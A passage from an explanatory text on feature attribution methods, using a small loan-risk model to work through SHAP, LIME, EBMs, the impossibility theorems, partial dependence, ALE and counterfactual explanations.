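| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The attributions are 0.175 for income and 0.225 for debt. They sum to 0.40, exactly the difference between 0.60 and 0.20.

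For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i. The second bracket is how much the expected prediction changes when one learns feature i after the features in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are 1/2.

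### Why this rule?

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, restate the four requirements, or axioms, that single out Shapley's rule:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole amount, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference in every situation get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
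- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two.

The applicant's case shows why only one set of attributions satisfies all four axioms. The 0.40 is the sum of three pieces: 0.10 from knowing income, 0.15 from knowing debt, and another 0.15 that appears only when one knows both. By the dummy axiom, debt gets none of the first piece, so by efficiency income gets all of it. Debt gets all of the second piece for the same reasons. The third piece requires both features, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them half, or 0.075. By additivity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares, which is 0.175 for income and 0.225 for debt. Any set of values v(S) breaks down into such pieces, so the argument works for any number of features. Biccari and colleagues extend it to models with several outputs. A model that predicts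 both default and early repayment needs a separate list of attributions for each, because any rule that mixes the two violates at least one axiom.

Lundberg and Lee start from slightly different properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness requires a feature missing from the case to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference in every situation as before.

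Some older methods violate consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) illustrate this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small models of disease risk. Model A gives a score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 points for a cough. One older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average score to the feature at that split. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, even though a cough counts for more in model B. The credit falls because model B's tree splits on cough first. The Shapley value of the cough rises from 30 in model A to 35 in model B.

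Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether people find an equal split natural. They showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. This is modest support, since the two symptoms play identical roles in model A. The applicant's income and debt play different roles, so it's less obvious that someone would arrive at 0.175 and 0.225 unaided.

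Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley's rule divides every interaction evenly among the features involved, however many there are. As a result, a reader can't tell from the attributions whether income counted by itself or only in combination with debt. A feature can even get an attribution of zero because it takes part in several interactions whose effects cancel out. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree models, give the effect of each pair of features separately, but the resulting table of all pairs takes longer to read.

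### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula requires a value for every set of features. Ten features have 1,024 sets, 20 have about a million, and each additional feature doubles the number. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation on a general model at about 20 features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for black boxes of any type, estimates the attributions from a sample of the sets. It represents each set as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each known feature, and fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from the row. This is the same kind of regression that LIME uses, but with different weights. A row with |z| ones out of M gets the weight

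π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ],

where C(M, |z|) is the number of rows with that many ones. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and with every row included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

The largest weights go to rows where almost all or almost none of the features are known. With ten features, a row with one known feature weighs 70 times as much as a row with five. These rows are informative because they show what a feature does almost alone or alongside almost all the others. For rows with no features or all features known, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is effectively infinite. In practice, the program requires the linear model to equal the average prediction when no features are known and the actual prediction when all are known.

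For the applicant, these conditions fix the starting value at 0.20 and the sum of the two attributions at 0.40. Taken alone, the two remaining rows give 0.10 for income (0.30 − 0.20) and 0.15 for debt (0.35 − 0.20), which leaves 0.15 of the 0.40 to assign. The rows have equal weights, so the least-squares solution adds 0.075 to each attribution, again giving 0.175 for income and 0.225 for debt. LIME has no such condition, and its closeness weights and yes-or-no ranges are a matter of judgement, so its total could stop at 0.48.

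KernelSHAP is slow because estimating each v(S) takes many predictions. If the program samples 500 sets and fills in each set's unknown features from 100 past applicants, it has to run the model 50,000 times to explain one decision. A fraud team that must respond within milliseconds can't wait for that. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict the attributions in a single step. The explanation is then a prediction and contains some error, although it stayed close to KernelSHAP's results in the paper's tests.

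TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. In the simple version that Lundberg and colleagues describe first, the program finds v(S) by starting at the top of a tree. It follows the applicant's branch when a question is about a known feature, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. In the bank's tiny model, the first question is about income. With only debt known, the program follows both branches and gives each a weight of one half. One branch leads to 0.10 and the other, after using the applicant's debt, to 0.60. Their average is 0.35, the same value as before.

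Repeating this for every set would still take too long. The fast version goes through each tree once and tracks what share of all possible sets would reach each end point. It counts sets of different sizes separately because Shapley's formula weights them differently. By additivity, the attributions for the whole model are the sums of those for its trees. The running time falls from order T·L·2^M to order T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree, M the number of features and D the maximum depth. With 100 features and trees ten levels deep, 2^M is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D.

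### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Every Shapley value depends on v(S), the prediction with some features unknown. Most models can't run with missing values, so the program has to fill them in. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) distinguish three common ways to do this.

With a **fixed baseline**, the program takes the missing values from one reference case. Suppose the bank chooses a customer who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and has a predicted risk of 0.10. The difference to explain is now 0.50, and the attributions are 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. Income now counts for more than debt, but it counted for less when the applicant was compared with the average of all applicants. If the reference customer earns $45,000, like the applicant, and owes $10,000, income gets zero and debt gets the full 0.40. All of these attributions are correct for the same model and applicant,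 but they answer different questions, such as "why is this person riskier than a prosperous customer?" and "why is this person riskier than someone on the same income?"

**Marginal values.** The program draws the missing values from past applicants, regardless of the current applicant's known features, and averages the predictions. Taking all the missing values from the same past applicant preserves the relationships among them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat drawing each value from a different applicant as a separate version, and compare eight versions of Shapley values in all.

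With conditional values, the program draws the missing values only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features. For an applicant known to have paid late fees, it fills in a history of late payments.

Marginal and conditional values are the same when the features are independent, as income and debt are in the tiny model. They can differ when features are correlated. Suppose a different model uses only late payments, and predicts a risk of 0.50 for people who have paid late and 0.10 for everyone else. The bank's records also include late fees, which the model doesn't use. Half of the customers have paid late, and exactly the same people have paid fees. The average prediction is 0.30, and an applicant with both gets 0.50.

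| Missing values come from | Late payments | Late fees |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed customer with neither | +0.40 | 0 |
| Past applicants, ignoring what is known (marginal) | +0.20 | 0 |
| Similar past applicants (conditional) | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the conditional version, the fees are as informative as the payments, because one implies the other. Whichever comes first in the order gets the full 0.20, so on average each gets 0.10, even though the model uses only one of them.

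Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for marginal values. In their view, an explanation should show what happens to the output if someone changes the program's inputs. Changing the fee entry alone wouldn't change the output, so fees should get zero. Because this argument concerns only the program's inputs and output, it requires no assumptions about cause and effect among the bank's customers. For the same reason, a marginal attribution doesn't show what would happen if the applicant started paying on time.

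Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the problem in a real dataset. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement). Conditional Shapley values still attributed part of the prediction to the other seven, while Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline were zero for those features. Someone who checked the conditional values for a protected feature like sex could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

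Marginal values have a weakness too, because they rely on cases that don't exist. In the late-fee example, the program runs the model on customers who paid late fees without ever paying late. This does no harm here because the model ignores fees. But a more flexible model that had learned from both features might give almost any output for such a customer, since its training data included none. The attribution would then partly reflect predictions that the bank will never use. *shapr* warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Aas, Jullum and Løland that favours conditional values in risk management for the same reason.

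*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about "indirect influence", over whether an explanation should credit features the model doesn't use. If a bank removes ethnicity from its data but keeps the postcode, the model may still treat ethnic groups differently. Some researchers want an explanation to reveal that, and conditional values can do so if the reviewer includes ethnicity among the features to explain. Others consider it a paradox to credit a feature that has no effect on the calculation.

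Chen and colleagues argued that the right kind of attribution depends on the question, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. A reviewer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should ask for marginal values and be suspicious of the bars for strongly correlated features. Conditional values can help a reviewer who suspects a proxy for a protected feature, but the reviewer should not read them as a list of the model's inputs.

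Many users don't know whether their SHAP values are marginal or conditional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but because these are hard to compute, KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent and computes marginal values instead. TreeSHAP has two modes. One fills in missing values from a comparison dataset and computes marginal values. The other uses the share of training cases that went down each branch, as in the procedure above, and only roughly approximates conditional values. If no tree splits on late fees, this second mode gives them a value of zero, whereas full conditional values would give them some credit. When features are correlated, the two modes can produce different charts for the same model and case.

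True conditional values are difficult to estimate because few past applicants match on several features at once. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the measurements meant that no two patients shared a value. Any single feature then identified the patient, so all ten features got identical attributions. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the result depends on how close the values must be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead estimates the conditional values with pretrained networks of the kind that now lead the accuracy rankings.

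### LIME, SHAP and an EBM side by side

Suppose that an EBM had learned the bank's tiny model exactly, and that it added up probabilities instead of log-odds to make the comparison easier. Its interaction table follows the standard form, in which every row and column averages zero. The methods would then explain the same 0.60 as follows:

| | LIME | SHAP | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
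| Income | +0.15 | +0.175 | +0.10 |
| Debt | +0.22 | +0.225 | +0.15 |
| Income and debt together | none | none | +0.15 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model needed | any | any (KernelSHAP) or trees (TreeSHAP) | the EBM itself |
| Work for one explanation | about 5,000 predictions | often tens of thousands of predictions (KernelSHAP) or one pass through the trees (TreeSHAP) | a few table look-ups |
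| Random variation between runs | yes | yes for sampled KernelSHAP, no for TreeSHAP | no |
| Main assumption | a linear model fits well near the case | the baseline suits the question | none about the calculation |

The EBM's column shows that 0.15 of the risk comes from the combination of low income and high debt. SHAP preserves the total but splits this amount between the income and debt bars, while LIME omits part of it. A loan officer could learn whether debt is dangerous regardless of income only from the EBM's version.

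When an EBM has no interactions, SHAP gives the same explanation as the EBM's own curves. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal Shapley values exactly reproduce the curves of any additive model, even when the features are correlated. They also trained an additive model with InterpretML on US census travel data and explained it with KernelSHAP as if it were a black box. The attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even though the curve had abrupt steps. For the earlier EBM with three features, if the interaction table is in the standard form for the baseline data, SHAP would split the +0.1 interaction equally between income and debt and show +0.45 for income, +0.95 for debt and +0.6 for late payments.

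LIME tries to approximate the model in the neighbourhood of a case, while SHAP compares the applicant's actual values with those in the baseline data, which may be far away. A Shapley value doesn't depend on how the model behaves for people slightly richer or poorer than the applicant, although SHAP is often described as a local approximation too. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A feature with a large weight therefore gets zero if the applicant is average on it, while a measure of local sensitivity would rank it highly. LIME and SHAP can thus disagree about an applicant without either containing an error, and how often they do so in practice is a question for experiments.

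The units can also differ. LIME explains a classifier's probability, while SHAP charts for boosted trees are often in log-odds, so a bar of 0.4 means 40 percentage points in a LIME chart but not in a log-odds SHAP chart.

Enouen and Liu use the connection between SHAP and additive models to test whether SHAP charts can be trusted for a given dataset. They prove that SHAP loses information whenever a model contains interactions, and that it can't distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that carry the same information. They therefore recommend training an additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the black box, or can closely imitate its predictions, SHAP charts are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it falls well short, one number per feature is probably too simple to describe the black box. In their experiments, the gap between the additive model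 and the black box was large for a model that identifies birds in photographs.

The test doesn't determine which baseline to use or how to fill in missing values, and the chart usually shows neither choice. Sundararajan and Najmi found that different versions of the Shapley value give different results even on very simple models, and Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state which version they computed. A chart for a loan officer could similarly include a line underneath that identifies the comparison group and warns when two of the features almost always occur together.

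## Do attributions show what would happen if a feature changed?

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, but attributions don't reliably show this. Even in a model with a single feature, debt can be credited with raising the predicted risk even though paying some of it off would not lower that risk.

The model f(x) = x(10 − x) has a mean output of 15 over a baseline of the whole numbers from 0 to 10. At x = 7 the output is 21, and because x is the only feature, its attribution is the whole difference, +6. Raising x to 8 lowers the output to 16, even though the attribution at x = 7 is positive.

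| x | Output | Attribution | Change in output if x rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −6 | +7 |
| 3 | 21 | +6 | +3 |
| 5 | 25 | +10 | −1 |
| 7 | 21 | +6 | −5 |
| 9 | 9 | −6 | −9 |

An attribution depends on how high the curve is compared with its average, while the effect of a small change depends on the curve's slope. The attributions at x = 3 and x = 7 are equal, but raising x slightly increases the output at 3 and decreases it at 7. The attribution is largest at x = 5, the top of the curve, where a small change has the least effect. Near x = 8.16, the output equals the mean, so the attribution is zero even though the curve is falling steeply.

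A different baseline can reverse an attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂² for a person whose x₂ is 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 across the population, the average of x₂² is 13 and the person's attribution for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. The model's slope at x₂ = 4 is −8 in both cases, so raising the person's x₂ slightly would lower the output.

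### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity.

Completeness, another name for the efficiency axiom, requires the attributions to add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. For models that are sums of single-feature curves, linearity requires each feature's attribution to be the same as if its curve were the whole model. Together, the two properties determine the attributions of any such model. Each feature gets the height of its curve at the person's value minus the curve's average height, as x did above.

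SHAP has both properties when it uses a fixed baseline or marginal values. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline case to the actual one. Conditional SHAP values violate linearity when features are correlated, since late fees can get a nonzero value even if the model ignores them. But conditional values are no safer for predicting the effect of changing a feature, because they equal the marginal values when there is only one feature.

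The theorem treats reading a chart as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that a slightly higher income raises the predicted risk, and the alternative that it lowers the risk. The reader uses any rule to choose between them from the attribution, and the rule may involve flipping a coin. Specificity is the probability that the reader accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis assumed true.

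Someone who ignores the chart and flips a fair coin achieves 0.5 on both measures. Someone who always rejects the null hypothesis has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. All such guessing gives a specificity of exactly 1 minus the sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

So no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is correct at least 90% of the time for every risk-lowering model, its guaranteed success rate on risk-raising models is at most 10%.

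The proof requires first that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The one-feature model shows how the proof works. Adding 8.25 to its output everywhere in the baseline except at 6, 7 and 8 raises the mean from 15 to 21, so the attribution at x = 7 falls from +6 to zero. Adding 16.5 instead makes the attribution −6. In all three versions, moving from 7 to 8 lowers the output by 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model in the family has both. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a change in the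 applicant's income even though income has the same attribution in both.

A positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a published study of cancer trials, where researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio. The hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups of patients.

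Shapley's rule discards much of the information about the model's behaviour because it gives each feature only one number. With ten features, the rule combines 1,023 differences from the average prediction, one for each non-empty set of known features, into ten attributions. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces a related failure to the linearity of Shapley's rule. With three or more features, one can change the values of the sets so that every Shapley value stays the same but a different order of adding features works best.

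### How often do the attributions mislead?

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how trained models usually behave. Bilodeau and colleagues first calculated an average for a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a comes from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

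They then tested neural networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. The outputs gave the correct answers to two questions: whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone.

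SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of the experiments. On the images, every method was close to guessing. On some of the tables, simpler local methods did much better, including LIME and the gradient (the model's slope for each feature at the case being explained). Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide.

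These results don't vindicate LIME's default settings for tables, because the experiment sampled its made-up cases close to the real one.

The test of direction may also understate what a careful reader could learn from SHAP, because it used only the attribution. Even in a linear model where more debt raises the predicted risk, someone with below-average debt gets a negative attribution for it. A reader who knows that the model is linear can recover the feature's weight by dividing the attribution by the person's value minus the average, unless the two are equal.

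Linear models are thus one exception to the impossibility result. Tiny changes are another, because the gradient gives their effect correctly if the model is smooth at that point. SHAP and Integrated Gradients remain unreliable even for tiny changes, because they depend on baseline cases far from the one being explained.

The theorem is also limited to one person's attributions. Plotting the attributions for many values of x would trace the curve of the one-feature model and show where it turns down. An EBM's bar for one applicant has the same weakness as a SHAP bar, but the reader can check the shape function behind it to see whether it rises or falls from the applicant's value.

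Boosted trees don't fit the theorem's assumptions exactly, because their output changes in steps. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about decision trees with a different argument. It starts with every function the model could be, given its prediction for one case. An explanation rules out some of these functions. Under the paper's definition, it is informative only if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than the original set, meaning less able to fit random noise.

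By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but become informative if the trees are known to be shallow. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, though counterfactual explanations become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose facts like these, or guarantee that an explanation holds for all cases within some distance of the applicant's. They doubt that, without such additions, today's local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation.

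These results again cover all possible models, and a model trained on ordinary loan records is probably much less erratic. But a reviewer who sees only the attribution bars can't check that. A commentary on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), compares the problem to clustering, where guarantees required assumptions so strong that the clusters would have been obvious from looking at the data.

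### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Many people also use attributions to rank features by importance. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that this ranking can be wrong.

Their argument depends on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the person's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a relevant feature belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

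Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features. In the bank's terms, the features could be whether an applicant has a guarantor and whether the applicant owns a home. The model gives these scores:

| | Homeowner | Not a homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantor | 1.5 | −0.5 |

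The applicant has a guarantor and owns a home, and the score is 1. A guarantor is enough for that score whether or not the applicant owns a home, so of these two features, only the guarantor is relevant.

To calculate the SHAP values, suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The average score is 0.75 overall, 1 among people with a guarantor and 1.25 among homeowners.

| Order | Guarantor | Home |
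|---|---|---|
| Guarantor first | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Home first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.50 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 |

The only relevant feature gets an attribution of zero, and the irrelevant one gets the whole difference between the model's output and its average. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous features and output, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features.

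One reply is that Shapley values explain why this applicant scores 0.25 more than average by dividing that difference among the features. Home ownership is a reasonable part of the explanation because homeowners do score higher on average. The +0.25 does not predict what would happen if the applicant sold the home. Shapley's dummy axiom guarantees that a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, but a feature that does make a difference can also get zero.

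In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) support this kind of reply with a general framework. They distinguish several meanings of "this feature has no importance". It can mean that the model's output never depends on the feature, or that the output doesn't respond to it near one particular case. It can mean that the feature carries no information about the outcome, or none beyond what the other features provide. It can also mean that removing the feature leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged, or that intervening on it has no effect in the world. They treat these as separate scientific questions and advise against comparing methods that address different ones.

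The critics partly accept the point about definitions. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but blame the quantity that SHAP divides with it, the expected prediction. They replace that quantity with one that gives a set of features a value of 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. The guarantor then gets an attribution of 1 and the home gets 0.

They implemented this in a program called nuSHAP and compared its rankings with SHAP's, using an overlap measure that gives most weight to the top three features and equals 1 for full agreement. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data and 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. So the choice of definition can change the rankings in practice, although low overlap doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

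The logical definition also has drawbacks. A feature counts as relevant even if it affects the prediction only in some implausible combination of values. For a numerical output, someone has to decide which changes are small enough to ignore. nuSHAP's scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. For complex models, the program checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases.

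An earlier paper by the critics, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), challenges defenders of SHAP to identify types of classifier for which the values provably don't mislead. Additive models with a numerical output partly meet this challenge. An irrelevant feature in such a model has a flat curve, so its marginal SHAP value is zero. But a relevant feature also gets a value of zero wherever its curve crosses its average, as x's did at 8.16. A reviewer therefore shouldn't use SHAP bars as a list of the features a decision depended on.

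### Changing a feature and running the model again

The simplest way to find out how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. The tiny loan model predicts a risk of 0.60 for the applicant who earns $45,000 and owes $30,000. SHAP gave 0.225 to debt and 0.175 to income, but these attributions don't show how changing either one would affect the prediction. Repaying $5,000 would lower the predicted risk to 0.20, while earning $5,000 more would lower it to 0.10, even though debt has the larger attribution. A raise of $4,000 would change nothing, because the model's income threshold is $50,000.

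Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries like these and prove a guarantee for them. Suppose that moving a feature by one unit can never change the output by more than L. A program has to determine whether some change of up to δ in the feature moves the output by at least ε. It tries n random values within that range and looks for an effect. It never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one with probability

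1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a single query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries have a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

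Several standard charts summarize such queries. One is **partial dependence**, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The program sets one feature to a value z for everyone in the dataset, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here j is the chosen feature, n is the number of people, and x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is all of person i's other features. Repeating the calculation for many values of z gives a curve. In the tiny loan model, the curve for income is 0.30 below $50,000 and 0.10 at or above it. At the applicant's income, the curve has the same value, 0.30, that marginal SHAP uses for "only income known", but it also gives values for other incomes.

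The average drop of 0.20 is much smaller than this applicant's 0.50. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid the averaging by drawing a separate line for each person. The line falls from 0.60 to 0.10 for people with high debts and from 0.20 to 0.10 for the rest.

Averaging can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the guarantor example, partial dependence shows that a guarantor raises the average score from 0.5 to 1, but for homeowners a guarantor lowers the score from 1.5 to 1. The effects can even cancel completely, as in a rule that Raskutti and colleagues use as a counterexample. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, both partial dependence curves are flat, even though changing either feature always changes the output.

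**Morris sensitivity analysis**, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991 for computer simulations, screens many features. The program starts from a random combination of feature values, changes one feature by a fixed step and records the change in output. It then changes the next feature without resetting the previous one, and continues until it has changed every feature once. It repeats this from other starting points. With M features and r starting points, the analysis takes r(M + 1) model runs, so 20 features and ten starting points require only 210 runs.

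Morris analysis, the sensitivity analysis that InterpretML includes, gives the average size of each feature's effects, ignoring sign, and their standard deviation. For the one-feature model with steps of one, the effects range from +9 to −9. They average zero, but their average size is 5 and their standard deviation is about 5.7. The average size shows that x matters, and the large standard deviation shows that its effect varies, but not whether the variation comes from a curve, as here, or from interactions with other features. Like partial dependence, Morris analysis doesn't describe a particular applicant.

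### Queries about impossible people

All of these methods can run the model on cases that could never occur. Suppose half of a bank's customers are 25 years old and have worked for about three years, while the other half are 55 and have worked for about 30. To draw the partial dependence curve at 30 years of employment, the program sets employment to 30 years for every customer, including the 25-year-olds, who cannot have worked that long.

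As with the artificial cases behind marginal SHAP values, the model's output for these customers could be almost anything. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.90 for them and 0.10 for the 55-year-olds, which puts the curve at 0.50 for 30 years of employment. At three years, the model predicts 0.30 for the younger customers and 0.20 for the older ones, which puts the curve at 0.25. On the chart, long employment appears to double the risk, even though it halves the predicted risk for the 55-year-olds, the only customers who can have worked for 30 years.

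Morris analysis is even more prone to this problem because it usually picks each feature's value from anywhere in its range, regardless of the others. Individual curves have the same problem, but a reader can look only at the part of a curve near the person's actual value, where the altered case is still believable.

Accumulated local effects, a method by the statisticians Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, applies that idea to the whole dataset. It divides the feature's range into short intervals. For the interval from 29 to 30 years of employment, it uses only the customers who have worked for between 29 and 30 years. It runs the model on each of them twice, once with 29 years and once with 30, and averages the differences. The curve is the running total of these averages:

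ALEⱼ(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)] − constant.

The first sum runs over the intervals up to z, and the second over the nₖ people whose values lie between zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The constant makes the curve's average zero. Since no 25-year-old has worked for 29 years, the calculation never uses the strange prediction of 0.90.

The method still averages over people, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Different parts of the curve also come from different people. The total drop from three years to 30 combines small changes for younger customers with small changes for older ones, so it doesn't show how the model would respond if one person's record changed by 27 years.

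### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation presents a changed case that gets the desired decision, rather than showing the response to every value. With the bank's cut-off at 30%, one counterfactual for the applicant in the tiny model is an income of $50,000 with the same debt, and another is a debt of $25,000 with the same income. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) stresses that what would change the decision is a different question from why the original prediction occurred. One can still combine the two by attributing the change in output between the real case and the counterfactual to the features that changed.

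DiCE, an open-source package whose name stands for "diverse counterfactual explanations", searches for several alternatives at once. Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan developed its original method, which looks for a set of k changed cases c₁ to cₖ that minimizes

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ distance(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ).

The first term is small when the changed cases receive the desired output y. The second keeps them close to the real case x, and the third rewards differences among them. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and diversity count. Diversity is useful because an applicant who can't earn more may still be able to repay a debt. The user can forbid changes to features such as age and limit the range of other features.

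Which option is "closest" depends on a judgement, such as whether $5,000 more in yearly income is a larger change than $5,000 less in debt. A heuristic search may also miss the closest option. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact methods that treat the search as a mathematical optimization problem. These methods can prove that no smaller change would work, but they become slow for large models.

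Anyone with access to the model can easily verify a counterfactual by running the model on the changed case. But a single counterfactual covers only one point, so it doesn't show whether an income of $48,000 or $55,000 would also lead to approval. This is why Günther and colleagues find that counterfactuals carry little information unless the user knows that the model's output changes gradually. The changed case can also be impossible, as can the cases used to compute a partial dependence curve. For example, a search may suggest removing late fees while keeping the three late payments that caused them, unless the user rules this out.

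### From the model's response to the world

Even a correct and realistic query shows only how the model's output would change. The tiny model would give the applicant a risk of 0.10 at an income of $50,000 if nothing else changed, but other things usually change too. If the applicant reached that income by changing jobs, a model that also used time with the current employer would receive two new values. The bank may also have changed its cut-off or retrained the model by the time the applicant returns.

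The distinction also matters when checking for discrimination. A reviewer might change an applicant's recorded sex and find that the score stays the same. According to Raskutti and colleagues, this kind of check corresponds to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. It doesn't establish demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of sex across the population. A model that ignores sex can still fail that standard if it uses other features that act as proxies for sex. Counterfactual fairness instead concerns how the prediction would change if one could intervene on a person's sex, including any effects on the other features.

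Querying the model cannot show whether the applicant would actually become more likely to repay. Repaying $5,000 or setting up automatic payments might improve the score but leave much of the real risk unchanged.

Raskutti and colleagues show that random assignment can close this gap. If chance alone determines who gets a treatment, the treatment is associated with the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it. To learn whether lower debt prevents defaults, the bank could offer repayment help to a random half of its eligible borrowers and compare how many in each half later default.

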